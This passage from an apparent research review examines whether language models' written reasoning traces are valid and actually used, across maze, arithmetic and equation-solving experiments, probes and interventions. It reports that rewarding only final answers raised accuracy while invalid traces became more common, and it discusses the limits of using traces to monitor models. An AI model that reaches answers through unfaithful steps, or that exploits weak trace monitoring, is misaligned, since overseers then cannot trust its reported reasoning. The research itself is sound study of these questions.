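| Mazes with longer corridors, Qwen3-8B | 99.3 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| iGSM, 20 operations | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |

Swapped traces beat no traces only for the small maze model. On the mazes with longer corridors, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with swapped traces than with none, while valid traces raised its accuracy by 21 points. On caves, however, it did best without any traces, at 61.5%, against 53.4% with valid traces and 38.1% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen results as consistent with their main finding, but they compare the swapped-trace model with Qwen3-8B before any maze training, when it solved 1.3% of corridor mazes. Nearly all of the gain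 over that baseline came from training on the solutions.

The small model may have improved because even a trace from another maze contains thousands of examples of which squares are neighbours. A small model trained from scratch may need that practice, whereas a larger one can learn the same information from the solutions. Puduppully and colleagues attribute the different results on unfamiliar problems to the way the problems change. The unfamiliar mazes have a new layout on a grid of the same size, while longer iGSM problems require more calculations in sequence, which a model can't do without writing them out. Polynomial derivations with more products or factors resemble iGSM in this respect.

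### Rewarding only the answer

The models described so far imitate traces that a program generated. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so an invalid trace that ends in a right answer gets the same reward as a valid one.

When Valmeekam and colleagues gave their maze models further training of this kind, the accuracy of the corridor model with valid traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the validity of its traces stayed almost unchanged at about 98%. The random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a result, it wrote both a valid trace and a correct path for about 39% of mazes, down from 46%. The swapped models improved to 99.5% and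 98.5% accuracy without ever writing a valid trace.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* is more favourable to language models. It argues that rewarding right answers also makes correct reasoning more likely, and its measure counts an answer only if the working is also right. The argument is plausible where valid steps lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. The paper's theory covers only the problems used in training, so it doesn't guarantee the same effect on others.

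The two findings are compatible. A swapped model has no valid traces to reward, so reinforcement learning can't make them more common. The random-wall model did produce valid traces, and their decline shows that rewarding correct answers can also favour invalid steps that reach those answers often enough. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and the task, and checking only the answers wouldn't reveal it.

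### The dispute over reading traces as thought

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw the broadest conclusion from this research. They object to calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking", because the words suggest a reader can see how the model reached its answer. One of their examples is the "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's output, which its developers presented as a moment of insight. People write "aha" when they suddenly understand something, but a model may write it because people do so in its training data.

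They apply the same argument to trace length, since some researchers treat a longer trace as a sign that a model is thinking harder. The corridor model's trace length rose with difficulty on familiar mazes but was unrelated to difficulty on random-wall mazes. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the model 100 grids with no maze to solve, it found a path in only five and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

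Kambhampati and colleagues are mainly worried about false trust. They cite a study in which people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's trace or a summary of it. They recommend checking the solution instead, and advise against relying on traces to monitor models for dangerous behaviour. Their position is more careful than the title suggests, since they deny only that a trace must have a meaning people can interpret, and accept that it sometimes may.

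The evidence comes largely from one research group. Kambhampati is an author of the maze study, the iGSM study and several others that the position paper cites. The models are small and the tasks are narrow, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to the most capable systems. They add that failures on iGSM are hard to dismiss because its error-free training data and fixed format offer unusually good conditions for valid traces. That is a good reason to test larger models, but we can't predict the results from it. Larger models may make fewer invalid steps, as Qwen3-8B did on corridor mazes. All its traces before correct paths were valid there, compared with 34% on caves.

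On iGSM problems with 20 operations, the model trained on valid traces got 83% right, while training on swapped traces, a heavier corruption, left the score near the baseline. This is a more serious objection to the broad claim by Valmeekam and colleagues that better performance doesn't require enforcing the meaning of traces. Valid content clearly helped on these problems, although the traces didn't have to be valid throughout.

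An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model failed to reason. The model may have calculated the right value internally and written the wrong symbol, as perhaps happened with the undefined capital U. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured whether a trace faithfully records the computation. Their results support the narrower claim that steps can be invalid even when they look plausible and the answer is right, especially on problems longer than those in training.

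Whether to check the steps of a symbolic derivation depends on what someone wants to know. A user who needs the normal form of a polynomial can follow Kambhampati and colleagues in checking the result and ignoring the working. A researcher who claims that a model can carry out the simplification has to check the steps as well, and check them again when the polynomials get larger.

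## Whether a model uses the steps it writes

Researchers test whether valid steps produced an answer by changing a written step and checking whether the later steps and the answer change too, or by examining the network's internal state for the quantities in the steps.

Synthetic derivations suit both kinds of test because a program can compute the correct equation after every step, including one that an experimenter has changed. The program can then check whether the model continued correctly from the change, ignored it or made an unrelated mistake.

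### Inserting operations into a solution

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations in one unknown. Their generator starts from whole-number solutions and builds an equation around them by applying operations to both sides. SymPy then checks that the equation has the intended solutions. The problems include linear, quadratic and cubic equations and take 3 to 12 operations to solve.

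The training solutions list the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", and also state the current equation after every k operations, where k varies. With k = 1 the model writes the equation after each operation, and with k = ∞ it writes only the operations and the answer. Another model learned to give only the answer.

During testing, a program sometimes replaces the model's next operation with a random one. In this example, with k = 1, the program inserted "add 5":

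| Operation on both sides | Current equation |
|---|---|
| start | −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122 |
| subtract 10 | −4(2x + 13) = −132 |
| add 5 (inserted) | −4(2x + 13) + 5 = −127 |
| subtract 5 | −4(2x + 13) = −132 |
| divide by −4 | 2x + 13 = 33 |
| subtract 13 | 2x = 20 |
| divide by 2 | x = 10 |

The insertion changes both sides of the equation in the same way, so the solution doesn't change. A model that follows its own steps still has to undo the insertion or allow for it later. Here the model undid it immediately.

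Without insertions, the k = 1 model solved 97.3% of the test problems, the k = ∞ model 58.7%, and the answer-only model 56.4%, so listing the operations without the equations hardly helped. The greater length of the k = 1 solutions doesn't explain the difference. When Nadgir and colleagues gave every model about the same amount of training text, the k = 1 model was trained on only 24,536 problems and did almost as well as it had with 50,000.

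In a second task, models answered questions about where characters in a story believe an object is. A model that restated each sentence and then the full current situation got 86.6% right. One that restated each sentence and then only what had just changed got 43.8%, although its traces were nearly as long.

### What happened after an insertion

Insertions reversed the ranking of the equation-solving models. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 1,000 test problems. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's percentages.

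| Model | Chance of insertion at each step | Right answers | With an insertion | Without an insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 20% | 333 | 88 | 245 |
| k = 1 | 30% | 190 | 65 | 125 |
| k = ∞ | 20% | 473 | 309 | 164 |
| k = ∞ | 30% | 428 | 340 | 88 |

For k = 1 and a 20% chance of insertion, the paper gives 26.4%, which is the share of the 333 right answers that followed at least one insertion, not the success rate on problems with insertions. Given the lengths of the problems, about 250 of the 1,000 should have had no insertions by chance. The k = 1 model solved nearly all of those but only about 12% of the rest, compared with about 41% for the k = ∞ model. With a 30% chance of insertion, the k = 1 model solved about 7% of the problems with insertions, and the k = ∞ model solved about 39%.

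So the successful correction in the example above is not typical. The k = 1 model usually failed after an insertion, probably in part because its training solutions contain no detours. An inserted division can also produce unfamiliar equations, such as 64/5 = −12x/5 − 44/5. These failures show that the answer depended on the steps, but they don't show that the model had a general method for solving whatever equation it reached.

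To find out why the k = ∞ model was more robust, Nadgir and colleagues measured derivation accuracy. A program removes the written equations and applies the listed operations, including any inserted ones, to the original problem. The derivation counts as correct if this produces a correct simplified form, such as x = 10 or (x − 5)(x − 3) = 0, and the final answer is right. Mistakes in the written equations don't affect this measure, and the researchers graded those equations separately.

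Derivation accuracy fell as k increased, with or without insertions. The k = 1 model almost never reached a right answer through invalid operations. The paper reports that 16.6% of the k = ∞ model's right answers had invalid derivations when there were no insertions, and up to 35% did when there were. The 35% figure seems too low. With a 30% chance of insertion, the k = 1 model had at most 190 correct derivations and the k = ∞ model had fewer, so more than half of the k = ∞ model's 428 right answers must have had invalid derivations. The 35% would make sense as a share of all test problems.

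The k = ∞ model might have skipped the inserted operations, or continued as if it had written the correct ones. Nadgir and colleagues tested both possibilities by regrading the derivations with the inserted operations removed or corrected. Derivation accuracy still did not match answer accuracy after either change. The model often got the right answer even when its list of operations was invalid both as written and after either change.

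### Errors that carry over

The written equations provide another test of whether a model uses its steps. Suppose a model starts with 2x + 6 = 20, subtracts 6, and writes 2x = 16 instead of 2x = 14. It then divides by 2. If it writes x = 8, it has followed its previous line. If it writes x = 7, the answer is correct for the original problem but doesn't follow from the previous line.

Nadgir and colleagues call the first outcome drift and the second recovery. Drift was more common when k was small, and recovery became more likely as k increased. In this test, x = 7 is evidence that the model did not get the equation from its previous line, even though a teacher would prefer that answer.

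They also replaced an equation in a correct solution with one from another problem that takes the same number of operations to finish. Models with small k tended to solve the new equation, even though the original problem was still in their context. This is more direct evidence than a wrong answer after an insertion, because the model has to produce the particular result that follows from the new equation.

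Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, applied the same reasoning to written multiplication. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply digit by digit and then altered one intermediate value. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8,493 × 7, the model wrote 59,471, the result implied by the false carry, instead of 59,451. But changing a carry from 0 to 9 in a multiplication by 1 left the partial product the same. The model seemed to copy the number being multiplied instead of assembling it from the digits it had written. A model can therefore use some of its written steps and bypass others in the same solution.

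Nadgir and colleagues conclude that their models reason step by step when k is small and rely on pattern recognition when k is large. The tests support the first claim better than the second. The k = ∞ model's answers depended only loosely on its written operations, but it may have carried out some of the algebra internally. The answer-only model solved more than half of the problems without writing any steps, and the experiments don't show how.

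### Reading a network's hidden states

At each layer, a Transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the hidden state without changing the Transformer. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the property.

Ye and colleagues used probes to study how their iGSM models choose steps. They cut off the text of a problem at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity, and trained a linear classifier on the last hidden state. They also let the training slightly adjust how the network encodes its input, since the network had never seen text in this form. To check that the probe was not learning the task by itself, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

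One probe predicted whether a quantity was needed to answer the question. At the end of the question, before the model had written any steps, it was right for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations and 94.7% in problems with 23. A second probe predicted whether one quantity depended on another, and it worked even before the question appeared. Always answering "no" would have been right 83% of the time on this task, but the trained probe identified more than 97% of the real dependencies.

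The probes also helped explain the model's mistakes. When Ye and colleagues changed the question at the end of a 15-operation problem, the first probe was still right for 93.4% of quantities. But for the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to calculate, it was right only 31.6% of the time. In most of these cases, the hidden state already encoded the quantity as necessary before the model wrote its first step.

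This suggests that the extra steps came from a faulty internal selection rather than random slips in writing. It doesn't prove that the model used the information the probe found. To settle that, an experimenter would have to change the internal marking of a quantity and check whether the model then calculated it.

Such a test is necessary because a hidden state can contain information that the answer doesn't depend on, as Merin (2026) shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. A language model was asked for the capital of the country that a given city is in, which requires the country but doesn't require writing it. At one position in the text, replacing the part of the hidden state that encodes the country usually changed the answer to match the new country. At a later position, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing the entire hidden state there had no effect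 on the answer.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing from a model's hidden state. Merin compared prompts that differed in only one digit and found clear traces of that digit in the hidden state at the position where the answer begins. Ordinary probes, which are given one prompt at a time, identified the digit with at most 52% accuracy, even after training on about 45,000 questions.

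The same method can test whether a model uses a step it has written. In one of Merin's tasks, a model first writes *b*, the sum or difference of two digits, and then calculates *a*, which depends on *b*. Replacing the internal encoding of the written *b* with the encoding from another problem changed *a* to match the new *b* in 81% of cases. Replacing a random part of the hidden state had no such effect.

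### Predicting wrong steps from the computation

A probe reads one hidden state and gives little information about how the network produced it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect wrong steps from how information flows through a network. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general language model, on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems.

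The researchers first replaced one component in each layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to give nearly the same output. A transcoder represents the calculation with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time, so researchers can sometimes identify what a feature responds to, such as multiplication. For each written step, a program drew a graph of which input tokens and features influenced the output, and how strongly. A classifier used properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and the density of connections, to predict whether the step was wrong.

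The scores below are the percentage of pairs of one right and one wrong step in which a method rates the wrong step as more suspicious. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier, trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Graph classifier, trained on Boolean | – | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Graph classifier, trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | – | 57.0 |
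| Graph classifier, trained on word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | – |
| Graph classifier, trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method using output scores | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best hidden-state probe | 53.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 |

The classifier was best on every task it was trained on but transferred poorly to the others. It seems to have learned what errors look like in one kind of problem rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning.

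Even on arithmetic, the classifier would not be a good grader. It would have to flag 37% of correct steps to catch 95% of wrong ones. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps are wrong, so about 97% of its warnings would be false alarms. A program that evaluates the expression is far more accurate and uses less compute. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a tool for research, not for practical checking.

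The labelling may also have made the task easier. For the two synthetic tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. The program prompted the model for the simplified expression after each step and checked that its value hadn't changed. The model's accuracy on the longer Boolean problems implies about 3,900 wrong answers, yet the final data contain only about 250 wrong steps. The filter probably removed most of the errors, perhaps including those hardest to classify.

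Two interventions provide some causal evidence. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and switched it off. The model then added 7 first and got 147, the right answer. In the other intervention, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected −42 to −41. These experiments show that the features could affect the two calculations, but not how often such changes would repair a mistake or spoil a correct step.

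### Altered steps in larger models

The equation-solving and iGSM models are small and trained on one format, so their behaviour may not carry over to general models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on problems it had originally solved. They altered one step in its solution, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school word problems and 40.9% on a harder collection of reasoning tasks.

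The different kinds of alteration made to the two sets of problems don't explain the gap. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in multistep arithmetic from the harder collection, 64.5% of the continuations went wrong. They conclude that written steps constrain the answer more when the task is difficult for the model.

They go too far, though, in calling the steps on easy problems "decorative". A model that corrects an altered number by rereading the question may still rely on the other steps. So a right answer after a change is harder to interpret than a wrong answer that follows from the change.

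Jia and Mu also found that probes could predict whether a model would follow an altered step, ignore it or correct it. But adding the direction found by a probe to the hidden states didn't switch the model from one behaviour to another. A combination of eight directions changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

Models trained to write long reasoning recover more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the traces of nine such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On problems that all nine could already solve, the models usually still reached the right answer, and the larger models were more robust. The models often recovered after expressing doubt with words such as "wait". Irrelevant or misleading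 insertions could more than triple the length of a trace.

The k = ∞ equation solver also got many answers right after an insertion, because its answers depended little on the operations it wrote. A model that writes "wait" and reworks the step has evidently responded to the inserted text, but counting right answers would not distinguish it from the equation solver.

Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the original problem and the most recent part of their traces. With about a tenth of the average trace available, both models kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on school word problems and 80% on harder mathematics. Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its accuracy on the word problems with only 70 recent tokens from the trace, but solved none of them with 70 tokens chosen at random.

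This shows that the models can continue from a short stretch of recent text, much as the k = 1 model continues from its latest equation. The result is weaker evidence that they depend on the particular values in that text, because random tokens also destroy the text's grammar and the original problem remains visible. Inserting valid but unhelpful operations into a large model's algebra would be more informative, because a program could check whether each later line reflects the insertion.
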